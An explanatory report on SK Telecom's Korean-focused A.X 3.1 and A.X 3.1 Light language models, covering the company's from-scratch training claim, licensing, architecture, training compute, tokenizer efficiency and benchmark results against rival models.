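# SK Telecom's A.X 3.1 models trained from scratch

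## What are the A.X 3.1 models, and why did SK Telecom build them?

A.X 3.1 and A.X 3.1 Light are large language models focused on Korean. The name is read "A dot X". SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, released them in July 2025, and anyone may download and run both. The standard model has 34 billion parameters and Light has 7 billion. When SK Telecom announced the standard model on 24 July, it stressed that it had developed the model from scratch, from design through training. It had made the same claim about Light two weeks earlier.

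SK Telecom already had a stronger model by then. On 3 July it had published A.X 4.0, which has 72 billion parameters and scores higher in Korean. It built that model by further training one from the Chinese company Alibaba. A.X 3.1, which SK Telecom presented as entirely its own, followed within a month.

### Training from scratch and continual pre-training

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Shorter stages afterwards teach the model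 to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The parameters need starting values before the model can make its first prediction. A developer who trains from scratch sets them at random, so whatever the finished model can do comes from that developer's own training. In continual pre-training (CPT), the developer starts with the trained weights of an existing model and keeps training it to predict tokens in new text, such as Korean text. The arithmetic is the same, but CPT costs the developer less because the model starts with grammar, general knowledge and some coding skill that another company has paid for.

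SK Telecom defines "from scratch" more loosely than this. In a footnote to *SKT, 독자 구축 LLM 에이닷 엑스 3.1 선보여* (2025), the Korean press release for Light, the company explains the term as building everything itself from the very first stage of the model. Read strictly, that excludes borrowed weights, but the footnote does not mention weights.

### SK Telecom's earlier language models

SK Telecom dates its work on language models to 2018. The first result was KoBERT, a Korean counterpart to Google's BERT, which analyses text rather than writing it. According to SK Telecom's *KoBERT*, a page about the project, the aim was to overcome BERT's limits in Korean. The model was very small by present standards, with 92 million parameters and a training set of 5 million sentences from Korean Wikipedia, according to the code repository, SKTBrain's *KoBERT*. In 2019 SK Telecom started using KoBERT in its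 customer-service chatbots.

SK Telecom followed in 2020 with a Korean version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text-writing model. It trained the model on 125 million sentences and released it as open source. The team used 64 graphics processors (GPUs) at Amazon Web Services, as The Asia Business Daily's *[New Wave] How Will GPT-3 Change the Future of Korean Language?* reported. Five years later, the company trained A.X 3.1 on its own supercomputer, Titan.

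In May 2022, SK Telecom opened a test version of A. ("A dot"), a Korean-language assistant for Android phones. Accounts of the model behind it differ in emphasis. K-ERC's *Meet SKT's new mobile virtual assistant A* (2022) includes a quotation that traces the assistant to OpenAI's GPT-3, while The Asia Business Daily's *SKT A. Dot, an 'AI Friend' Capable of Everyday Conversations* says SK Telecom developed a Korean version of such a model on its own. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so SK Telecom most likely borrowed the design and trained the model itself. The company now describes that model as an in-house A.X.

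In 2023 SK Telecom announced a "multi-LLM" strategy for business and government customers. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Advances Multi-LLM... Targeting Generative AI Market for Enterprise and Public Use* describes it as combining SK Telecom's own model with those of the American company Anthropic and the Korean company Konan. In 2024 SK Telecom added A.X 3.0 to the A. assistant, where the Light version summarised users' phone calls. A.X 3.1 Light is the upgrade of that Light version.

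SK Telecom says that it also built A.X 3.0 from scratch, so its in-house line was about a year old and in commercial use before A.X 3.1 appeared. In May 2025, SK Telecom began using A.X 4.0, the model with the Chinese base, for call summaries, which had been the in-house line's best-known use. By July, the company was writing about A.X 3.0 Light's part in that service in the past tense.

### The two tracks

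SK Telecom follows what it calls a two-track strategy. The A.X 3 series is the in-house line, meant for self-sufficiency, and the A.X 4 series is the adapted line, for uses where performance and efficiency matter most.

The adapted line starts from Qwen2.5, a model family whose weights Alibaba had published. According to SK Telecom's *SK텔레콤, 에이닷 엑스 4.0 지식형 모델 오픈소스로 공개* (2025), the company trained Qwen2.5 further on a large amount of Korean text and gave it a tokenizer of its own design, the component that splits text into tokens. A model costs less to run when it needs fewer tokens for the same Korean sentence. The company aimed the adapted models at Korean businesses, including those that worry about leaks and want to install a model on their own servers.

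This track benefits mostly from Alibaba's spending. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *More, Better Open Source Options*. SK Telecom trained A.X 3.1 on 2.1 trillion, less than an eighth as many. On KMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Korean, SK Telecom reports scores of 78.3 for A.X 4.0 and 69.2 for A.X 3.1. Some of that gap must come from A.X 4.0's size, since it has more than twice as many parameters, but the head start in training probably contributes too.

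Building on Qwen makes SK Telecom dependent on Alibaba, partly in legal terms. The official model card, SK Telecom's *A.X 4.0* (2025), states that the 72-billion-parameter model carries Alibaba's Qwen licence. According to the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, anyone whose commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users must request a separate licence from Alibaba. Developers who use Qwen to build or improve another model, and then distribute it, must also display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. The Hugging Face user misdelivery quotes this clause in full in *Question*. Neither condition is much of a burden in practice. South Korea has about 52 million people, so a purely domestic service could not reach the user limit. But a company that wants to present its model as a national achievement may well object to displaying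 the label.

Future versions of Qwen carry a larger risk, because SK Telecom doesn't control what Alibaba publishes next or on what terms. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model* reported that Alibaba intended to make the largest commercial users of its next open Qwen model negotiate an agreement first. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* put the threshold for the largest model, Max, at $50 million. These terms don't apply to Qwen2.5, and Alibaba still releases the 27-billion-parameter version freely. They would matter if SK Telecom wanted to adapt the largest Qwen model for a large business.

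SK Telecom argues that it secured "data sovereignty" for A.X 4.0 because it ran all of the continual pre-training on its own data with no outside connection. That argument covers only the Korean text the company added, since Alibaba had already chosen the 18 trillion tokens used to train the base model.

By training models from scratch, SK Telecom can choose the data and design, set the licence, and give its staff practice in the initial pretraining that continual pre-training lets a company skip. But it gives up the knowledge it would inherit from an existing model and has to pay for pretraining itself. The company calls what it gains "sovereign" AI, which Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* explains as the ability to build and run AI services with domestic infrastructure, data and workforce.

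### Why publish a weaker 34-billion-parameter model?

One reason SK Telecom gives for A.X 3.1 is its smaller size. The company says the model achieves roughly 90% of A.X 4.0's performance in the same Korean-language service with less than half the parameters, and invites users to choose whichever suits their equipment. SK Telecom published A.X 3.1 at two bytes per parameter. In that format, its weights need about 69 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 144 for A.X 4.0. A.X 3.1 therefore fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU, with little room left for the text being processed, while A.X 4.0 needs at least two.

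Size alone doesn't explain the decision, because Alibaba also offered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which SK Telecom could have adapted to Korean to get a mid-sized model with far less effort. Pretraining a 34-billion-parameter model makes sense only if the company valued the pretraining for its own sake. That fits its other stated reasons, self-reliance and a base for later work. SK Telecom had improved coding and mathematics in A.X 3.1 so that it could later turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. By 2026 the in-house line had grown to *A.X K2*, with 688 billion parameters.

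The release date suggests that SK Telecom also wanted to support its bid for government funding. On 24 July, the day A.X 3.1 came out, the company presented its bid for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, a competition in which the science ministry funds domestic teams to build large models. A model with no foreign base was an obvious thing to show the judges. The headline of the Korean announcement, SK Telecom's *SKT, 자체 LLM 기술 바탕으로 초거대 AI 모델 도전* (2025), is about the company's attempt to build a very large model using its own technology, and most of the text describes the consortium behind the bid. The consortium planned to build its new model on A.X and its members' own models and data. SK Telecom was one of 15 contenders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Releases Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1' as Open Source*.

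SK Telecom has not said that it published A.X 3.1 to win the competition. The bid probably explains the timing and publicity of the release better than the decision to build the model, since SK Telecom already had an in-house model, A.X 3.0, in 2024.

### The July 2025 releases

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 | 72 billion | Qwen2.5 | 3 July 2025 | Qwen licence |
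| A.X 4.0 Light | 7 billion | Qwen2.5 | 3 July 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 7 billion | From scratch | 11 July 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| A.X 3.1 | 34 billion | From scratch | 24 July 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

At the end of July, SK Telecom released two more models, one built on A.X 4.0 Light that processes images as well as text, and a small encoder for long documents. This brought the month's total to six, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *SKT unveils Korean-specialized VLM on Hugging Face* (2025).

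SK Telecom's *A.X LLM Series*, the overview page on its open-source site, lists the whole family under Apache 2.0. This conflicts with the model card published with the weights of the 72-billion-parameter A.X 4.0, and a business planning to use that model should go by the card.

Both A.X 3.1 models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive software licence. Users may run and change the models, sell products that contain them, and distribute altered versions under other terms. They don't need SK Telecom's permission or owe it a fee, however many customers they have. When they redistribute a model, they must keep the copyright notices, include a copy of the licence, and mark the files they have changed.

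### What SK Telecom published, and how to run it

The models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The official file page for the standard model, SK Telecom's *A.X-3.1*, holds 69.4 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights, which are split into 15 files. The page also includes the configuration, the tokenizer's vocabulary and rules, the licence, and a card that describes the model. It has no training data, training code or snapshots from partway through training. SK Telecom calls the release open source, but "open weights" is more exact, because outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot repeat its training.

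The model card, SK Telecom's *A.X 3.1* (2025), has short example programs for running the model with two widely used free packages, Transformers and vLLM. With Transformers, a user names the model in a few lines of Python, and the package downloads the files and loads them onto the available GPUs. With vLLM, one command starts a server that other programs can query in the same format as OpenAI's models. An optional setting lets the model call outside functions, such as a currency converter. By default, the model handles up to 32,768 tokens at a time, and users can raise this to 131,072 by editing one entry in the configuration file.

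Unlike the A.X 4.0 model card, the A.X 3.1 card has no links to a chat page or a free API where people can easily try the model. An archived copy of the card from 12 November 2025 shows that none of Hugging Face's partner hosting companies offered A.X 3.1 at the time, so anyone who wanted to use the model through Hugging Face had to find hardware to run it on.

### Uptake

That copy of the card shows 2,773 downloads in the preceding month, one fine-tune (a version trained further for a particular purpose) and three quantizations (versions compressed to take less memory). A copy of the smaller model's card, SK Telecom's *A.X 3.1 Light*, from 22 January 2026 shows 210 monthly downloads, one fine-tune and four quantizations. These download numbers are modest, but they are also rough, because Hugging Face counts requests for files, not people, and a company that downloads the model once can use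 it for years without adding to the count.

One practical reuse is ArtusDev's *EXL3 Quants of skt/A.X-3.1*, which offers the standard model in eight compressed versions, from 8 bits per parameter down to 2.5. SK Telecom's original uses 16. At 4 bits, the weights take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

In 2026, a year after Light's release, Korean developers used it as a base for models aimed at the K-AI leaderboard, a public ranking of models on Korean tests. One developer, youngseok12, made *AX-3.1-Light-sft_v3_0* by training Light on 36,000 examples from Korean datasets on law, accounting, medicine and news, as an experiment for that year's K-DATA SCIENCE hackathon. The resulting model had 261 monthly downloads, more than the figure listed for Light in January.

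Another developer, jwg0830, judged in *AX-3.1-Light-sft_v0_2* that Light usually had the right answers to exam-style questions but did not always give them in the form that automatic marking requires. After the developer trained it on 5,801 examples, the share of correct and properly formatted answers rose from 87.3% to 90.4% on 1,350 questions the developer had put together. Those are not official leaderboard scores, and the developer warns against taking the absolute figures at face value. An earlier version, *AX-3.1-Light-sft_v0_1*, had 249 monthly downloads in August 2026.

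## How were the models designed and trained?

A.X 3.1 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It uses the layout that Meta published with its Llama models, according to FriendliAI, a model-hosting company whose site describes a compressed copy of A.X 3.1. Many developers train their own weights in this layout, partly because existing software can then run the resulting models. SK Telecom chose its own dimensions for both models and lists them on the model cards.

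| | A.X 3.1 | A.X 3.1 Light |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 32 |
| Hidden size | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward size | 21,824 | 10,880 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 32 |
| Default input limit, in tokens | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 2.1 trillion | 1.65 trillion |

A.X 3.1 represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, a length called the hidden size. The model looks up the token's initial list in a table, then passes it through 48 layers, each of which adjusts it in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, the feed-forward step, works on each token separately, expanding its list to 21,824 numbers and shrinking it back to 8,192. After the last layer, another table converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to choose the next token.

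In both models, the feed-forward size is about 2.7 times the hidden size. Early transformers used a ratio of four, with two weight matrices in each feed-forward layer. The Llama layout has three, so the lower ratio keeps the number of weights about the same.

The model computes attention in several parallel heads. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to get a weight for each token, then takes the weighted average of the values. Several query heads can share one set of keys and values, so the model cards list the number of key-value heads separately.

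### Counting the parameters

These dimensions, together with the vocabulary size of 102,400 that FriendliAI lists, are enough to count the standard model's parameters.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and attention output, per layer | 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 134.2 million |
| Keys and values, per layer | 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 16.8 million |
| Feed-forward step, per layer | 3 × 8,192 × 21,824 | 536.3 million |
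| One layer | sum of the above | 687.3 million |
| All layers | 48 × 687.3 million | 32.99 billion |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 102,400 × 8,192 | 1.68 billion |
| Whole model | | 34.67 billion |

At two bytes per parameter, the total comes to 69.34 gigabytes. The 15 weight files in SK Telecom's repository add up to 69.33, so the published dimensions do describe the published model. (FriendliAI gives the original size as 64.6 GB, which is the same amount in binary gigabytes.)

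The calculation also gives the number of query heads, which the card omits. The 1,024 in the table is 8 key-value heads times 128 numbers per head, and a hidden size of 8,192 divided by 128 gives 64 query heads. If SK Telecom had used 32 query heads of 256 numbers each, the keys and values would need twice as many weights and the files would total about 71 gigabytes.

For Light, the same method gives 7.26 billion parameters, assuming it has the same vocabulary. The two tables make up over 11% of that total, compared with about 5% in the standard model.

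### Memory and long inputs

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model generates text, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each conversation needs its own, so the cache often limits how many users one GPU can serve.

A.X 3.1 uses grouped-query attention, with eight query heads sharing each set of keys and values. Alibaba uses the same technique, and the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) gives efficient use of the key-value cache as the reason. In A.X 3.1, each token takes up about 197 kilobytes of cache across the 48 layers, so a full input of 32,768 tokens takes 6.4 gigabytes. If each of the 64 query heads had its own keys and values, the full input would take about 52 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte GPU has just enough room for the weights and the 6.4-gigabyte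 cache, but not for the larger one.

Light doesn't save memory this way because it has as many key-value heads as query heads, 32 of each. Each token therefore takes about 524 kilobytes of cache, and a full input takes 17 gigabytes. That is more than the standard model needs for the same number of tokens, and more than Light's weights, which take about 14.5 gigabytes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and only 4 key-value heads, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Its heads are the same size as Light's, so it needs about a ninth as much cache per token.

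SK Telecom does not explain this choice. The choice makes little difference for a short question from one user, but a service that summarises many long phone calls at once, as Light's predecessor did, would need noticeably more GPU memory.

The setting that extends the standard model's input to 131,072 tokens uses a method called YaRN. Llama-type models mark a token's position by rotating parts of its queries and keys by angles that grow with position. Some parts rotate quickly and help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. Others rotate so slowly that they don't complete a full turn within the trained length. On longer inputs, these slow parts would reach angles that didn't occur in training, and the model's answers would get worse.

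YaRN slows these parts down. With the factor of four that SK Telecom specifies, they reach the same angles at token 131,072 that they previously reached at token 32,768. YaRN leaves the fastest parts unchanged, because slowing them would make the order of nearby words harder to distinguish, and it partly slows those in between.

The longer input also needs four times as much cache, about 26 gigabytes, so the uncompressed model no longer fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The A.X 3.1 card reports no test of how well the model uses long documents, though SK Telecom reports one for A.X 4.0. Light's card lists a limit of 32,768 tokens, with no instructions for extending it.

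### The training data

SK Telecom says it collected and curated 20 trillion tokens from "diverse domains". It trained the standard model on 2.1 trillion of them and Light on 1.65 trillion. The company ran the whole collection through its own pipeline, which filtered the text for quality and added synthetic data (text written by language models). It describes the resulting training set as multilingual, with a primary focus on Korean.

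SK Telecom doesn't explain in the model cards why it left so much of the collection unused. Cost is probably one reason, since training the standard model on all 20 trillion tokens would have taken nearly ten times as much computing. The company may also have wanted to use only the best text.

SK Telecom also says that Light had "two-stage training with STEM-focused data" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), but does not give the size of either stage. Developers commonly train on general text first and save more demanding material for the end, when the adjustments to the weights become smaller and smaller. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes this order for SK Telecom's later 519-billion-parameter model, so Light's two stages probably followed it too.

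The model cards don't list the data sources or give the shares of Korean, English and code. They also don't state how much of the text was synthetic or which models generated it.

The missing information about synthetic text matters most for a model that SK Telecom presents as independent. A model trained on another model's output acquires some of that model's knowledge, even if it doesn't reuse its weights. SK Telecom disclosed more about A.X K1, for which it used A.X 4.0 Light to rephrase Korean web pages and a group of open-source models, including A.X 4.0, to turn difficult texts into worked reasoning. Both A.X 4.0 models are based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If SK Telecom used similar models to produce training text for A.X 3.1, then A.X 3.1 indirectly draws on Alibaba's work. Nothing the company has published about A.X 3.1 confirms this or rules it out.

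### Titan and the amount of computing

SK Telecom trained both models on Titan, a supercomputer that Financial News' *SKT Unveils Multimodal and General Document Interpretation Technology* (2025) describes as self-built. According to the article, the company also used Titan to train A.X 4.0, part of its adapted line. The model cards don't give Titan's size, its GPU type, or the length of either training run.

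The amount of computing is easier to estimate. The standard rule is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also uses this rule. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters.

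- A.X 3.1: 6 × 34.67 billion × 2.1 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs
- A.X 3.1 Light: 6 × 7.26 billion × 1.65 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs

While training A.X K1, SK Telecom got about 300 trillion operations per second from each Nvidia H200 GPU. At that speed, 1,000 GPUs would finish the standard model in about 17 days and Light in under three. Titan may well have been slower. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, small experiments, later training to follow instructions, and the generation of synthetic text.

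SK Telecom claims that Light needed only a fifth to a sixth as much computing as models that perform about as well. This claim can be checked against two of the models on Light's model card. MMLU, in the last column, is the English test on which KMMLU is modelled.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated FLOPs | Multiple of Light | KMMLU | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 3.1 Light | 1.65 trillion | 7.2 × 10²² | 1 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
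| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 trillion | about 8 × 10²³ | about 11 | 49.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | about 24 | 63.5 | 82.9 |

The claim looks modest in Korean, where Light beats Qwen2.5-7B by 12 points with about an eleventh of the compute and comes within two points of Qwen3-8B with about a twenty-fourth. In English, neither Qwen model is a fair match because both score well above Light. EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, from the Korean company LG, is also on the card and would fit the claimed ratio if LG trained it on roughly 8 to 9 trillion tokens.

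Much of Light's advantage probably comes from SK Telecom's focus on Korean, the language KMMLU tests, while Alibaba spread its computing across many languages. Light's training compute was not unusual for a Korean model of its size. Tri-7B, from the Korean company Trillion Labs, took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOPs by *UberWeb*'s estimate, 30% more than Light.

### The tokenizer

A.X 3.1 also fits more Korean text into each token than most foreign models do. Its repository includes a list of merges, which indicates that its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. To build such a tokenizer, a program starts with single bytes, the smallest units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

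The choice of sample therefore determines which languages get the long tokens. A Korean syllable takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so the five-syllable greeting 안녕하세요 ("hello") takes 15. A tokenizer that had learned no Korean merges would split the greeting into 15 tokens. One that had learned each syllable would use five, and one that had learned the whole greeting would use just one.

The gains on ordinary text are smaller but still large. *Efficient and Effective Vocabulary Expansion Towards Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes adding Korean tokens to the vocabulary of an existing model, SOLAR. This cut the number of tokens needed for 6.7 gigabytes of text from 3.1 billion to 1.6 billion. Such gains don't have to make English tokenization worse. The developers of *KORMo* (2025), an open Korean-English model, built tokenizers that matched commercial ones in English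 and did much better in Korean.

SK Telecom says that A.X 3.1, A.X 3.1 Light and A.X 4.0 each need about 33% fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same Korean input. The model cards don't describe the test, and the company's July 2025 announcement worded the result differently. Citing internal testing, it said A.X 4.0 had "approximately 33% higher token efficiency". Taken literally, that means each token covers a third more text, so the same input would need only 25% fewer tokens.

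The A.X K1 report gives token counts, though for a newer tokenizer with a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. It compares that tokenizer's average number of tokens per sample with those of o200k, which GPT-4o uses, and Qwen3's tokenizer.

| Text | A.X K1 | OpenAI o200k | Qwen3 | A.X K1 against o200k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, general | 526.72 | 811.71 | 905.82 | 35% fewer |
| Korean, mathematics | 812.99 | 1,173.98 | 1,297.56 | 31% fewer |
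| Korean, reasoning | 5,520.06 | 7,273.03 | 7,890.16 | 24% fewer |
| English, general | 792.28 | 769.31 | 794.79 | 3% more |

A.X 3.1 could therefore plausibly use 33% fewer tokens than GPT-4o on everyday Korean, though probably not on all Korean text. The A.X 4.0 line provides some further support. Financial News reported that an image-reading model built on A.X 4.0 Light uses about 41% fewer text tokens than a Qwen2.5 model for the same Korean. Qwen2.5 has essentially the same tokenizer as Qwen3, which produces 12% more tokens than OpenAI's on the general Korean samples above. Together, these figures imply that A.X 4.0 uses about 34% fewer tokens than GPT-4o. This is only a rough check because the two comparisons used different texts, but it favours "33% fewer tokens" over the announcement's wording.

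A.X 3.1 and A.X 4.0 probably share a tokenizer. SK Telecom reports the same token savings for both, and both have vocabularies of 102,400 tokens. The matching size is weak evidence by itself, because LG's EXAONE 3.5 also has a vocabulary of 102,400, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. Such coincidences are not surprising, since developers often choose multiples of 128 to suit GPU hardware. Comparing the two A.X models' vocabulary files would show whether the tokenizers are the same.

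Because the models' tokenizer uses a third fewer tokens than GPT-4o's, a 32,768-token input holds about 50% more Korean text.

The tokenizer also affects the training figures, since 2.1 trillion of SK Telecom's tokens hold more Korean text than 2.1 trillion of Alibaba's. If the entire training set had been Korean, it would have come to roughly 3.6 trillion tokens with Qwen's tokenizer. That upper limit is only a fifth of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5.

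## How well do the models perform?

In SK Telecom's own tests from mid-2025, both models were strong in Korean for their size and weak in English knowledge and some kinds of coding. Nearly all the published scores come from the company, so it matters what the tests measure and which models it chose for comparison.

### The Korean tests

KMMLU has 35,030 multiple-choice questions, which Son, Lee and colleagues (2024, *KMMLU*) took from real Korean exams rather than translating MMLU's English questions. They cover 45 subjects, from history to gas engineering. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. People who sat the original exams averaged 62.6%, and most of the licensing exams require 80% to pass. Both figures are only rough comparisons for a model's score, because the researchers built the test from the questions that people most often got wrong. GPT-4, the best model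 they tried in early 2024, scored 60%.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced two newer, smaller benchmarks, KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Pro, in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*. Most of the team works at LG AI Research, which develops the rival EXAONE models. They used GPT-4o to check KMMLU and found faults in 7.66% of its questions, such as wording that gave away the answer. For KMMLU-Redux, they kept 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams, corrected errors by hand, and dropped questions that most of the small models they tried could answer. Models therefore score lower on it than on KMMLU.

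KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the licensing exams of 14 professions, including physicians, lawyers and accountants. Hong and colleagues report both the share of correct answers and the number of exams a model would pass. Passing most exams requires at least 40% in every subject and 60% overall. SK Telecom reports only the share of correct answers.

*CLIcK* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of Korean culture and language with 1,995 questions, on topics from tradition and pop culture to grammar. Most of the questions come from six Korean exams. GPT-4 wrote roughly a third from a textbook for immigrants, and Korean-speaking researchers checked those. The original method asks each question several times with the options in a different order and averages the results, so that a model gains nothing by favouring one letter.

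SK Telecom ran these tests in a format it calls "chat CoT" (chain of thought), in which the model writes out its working before it answers. A program then compares the final answer with the correct one.

### Results for the standard model

SK Telecom compared A.X 3.1 with models of similar size from Alibaba, Google and LG. All scores are percentages.

| Test | A.X 3.1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-3-27B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
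|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 69.73 | 61.93 | 59.45 | 57.17 |
| KMMLU-Redux | 62.66 | 52.15 | 54.85 | 48.32 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 54.89 | 52.34 | 50.43 | 45.39 |
| CLIcK | 77.09 | 68.17 | 71.03 | 69.42 |
| MMLU (English knowledge) | 75.20 | 83.4 | 82.35 | 77.1 |
| IFEval (following English instructions) | 87.11 | 82.27 | 82.45 | 82.67 |
| MATH (English mathematics) | 75.40 | 73.26 | 80.72 | 61.64 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 75.00 | 82.32 | 78.66 | 77.44 |
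| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 23.34 | 26.9 | 30.55 | 17.2 |

A.X 3.1 scores highest on all four Korean tests and lowest on MMLU. The other three models score about 20 points higher on MMLU than on KMMLU, while A.X 3.1 scores only 5 points higher. The two tests contain different questions, so one model's gap means little by itself, but the difference between the models' gaps shows how heavily SK Telecom favoured Korean.

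A.X 3.1 is weak on factual knowledge in English, but it has the best score for following English instructions and the second-best for English mathematics. In coding, it is last on HumanEval+ but beats EXAONE on LiveCodeBench. A developer can train a model to follow instructions with a fairly small set of examples, whereas broad factual knowledge depends more on how much text the model was trained on, and A.X 3.1 was trained on far less than the Qwen models were.

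### Results for Light

The smaller model shows a similar pattern, but it had a stronger rival in Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's next generation. These are the scores that SK Telecom reports:

| Test | A.X 3.1 Light | Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | EXAONE-3.5-7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 61.70 | 63.53 | 49.56 | 53.76 |
| KMMLU-Redux | 52.34 | 55.74 | 38.58 | 42.21 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 45.54 | 50.71 | 38.87 | 40.11 |
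| CLIcK | 71.22 | 63.31 | 58.30 | 64.11 |
| MMLU | 66.95 | 82.89 | 75.40 | 72.20 |
| HumanEval+ | 73.78 | 77.44 | 74.39 | 76.83 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 61.64 | 62.17 | 68.50 | 64.29 |

Light scores 8 points higher than Qwen3-8B on CLIcK but lower on all three versions of KMMLU. Much of KMMLU covers subjects such as engineering and accounting, which a model can partly learn from text in any language. CLIcK covers facts that appear mainly in Korean sources, so the focus on Korean helps most there. On MMLU and both coding tests, Light has the lowest score in the table.

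### Comparison with A.X 4.0

SK Telecom cited two tests in its July 2025 announcement to support its claim that A.X 3.1 reaches about 90% of A.X 4.0's performance. A.X 3.1 scored 69.2 on KMMLU, compared with 78.3 for A.X 4.0 (88%), and 77.1 on CLIcK, compared with 85.7 (90%). These ratios make the gap look smaller than a comparison of errors does, since A.X 3.1 gave 42% more wrong answers than A.X 4.0 on KMMLU.

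SK Telecom's *A.X-4.0-Light*, a model card that also covers the larger A.X 4.0, allows a comparison on more tests.

| Test | A.X 3.1 | A.X 4.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Redux | 62.66 | 74.18 | 84% |
| KMMLU-Pro | 54.89 | 72.43 | 76% |
| MMLU | 75.20 | 86.62 | 87% |
| MATH | 75.40 | 74.28 | 102% |

A.X 3.1 matches the larger model in mathematics, which SK Telecom had set out to improve, but falls well short of 90% on professional licensing questions. That gap would matter far more to a company choosing a model for legal or medical work in Korean than the headline ratio suggests.

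The card also lists a CLIcK score of 83.51 for A.X 4.0, about two points below the announcement's 85.7. Using the card's score raises the CLIcK ratio from 90% to 92%.

Press reports presented similar ratios for Light as test scores. RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom launches Korean-specific AI model as open source* gave Light 96% on KMMLU and 102% on CLIcK. These figures are Light's scores divided by those of A.X 4.0 Light, which is why one exceeds 100%. The article also misstates the size of A.X 4.0 Light as 72 billion parameters, the size of the standard A.X 4.0, instead of 7 billion.

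The first ratio matches the model cards, where the KMMLU scores are 61.70 and 64.15 (96%). The second ratio is 102%, but the CLIcK scores on the cards, 71.22 and 68.05, give 105%. SK Telecom probably ran CLIcK more than once, since its two Light cards, published eight days apart, list different CLIcK scores for competing models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 60.56 on one and 58.30 on the other. CLIcK has only 1,995 questions, so chance alone can move a score by about two points either way, and the difference between 102% and 105% doesn't matter in practice.

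### Problems with the comparisons

The standard model's card also gives slightly different scores in its summary (69.2 for KMMLU and 77.4 for CLIcK) and its table (69.73 and 77.09). SK Telecom doesn't explain the differences, but they are too small to change any ranking.

A more important limitation is that SK Telecom compared A.X 3.1 with Qwen2.5 but not the newer Qwen3, which it compared with its other three July models. It also used LG's EXAONE 3.5 rather than EXAONE 4.0, which LG released that same month, perhaps too late for SK Telecom to test. Hong and colleagues tested both Qwen3 and EXAONE 4.0.

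| Model | KMMLU-Redux | KMMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A.X 3.1 | 62.66 | 54.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 64.98 | 58.86 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, without reasoning | 64.79 | 60.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 68.77 | 61.14 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, with reasoning | 72.71 | 67.67 |

EXAONE and Qwen both beat A.X 3.1 on the two tests, even without reasoning. Since the scores come from two teams, small differences could be due to the test set-up. But both teams also tested Gemma-3-27B, and their scores for it are within a point of each other. LG has an interest in EXAONE's score, though not in Qwen's. A.X 3.1 was therefore probably not the strongest Korean-language model of its size when SK Telecom released it, at least on these two tests.

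A.X 3.1 would probably pass about 3 of the 14 professional exams. This is a rough estimate from the same results, in which Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-14B each pass 3 with similar scores of about 53% on KMMLU-Pro.

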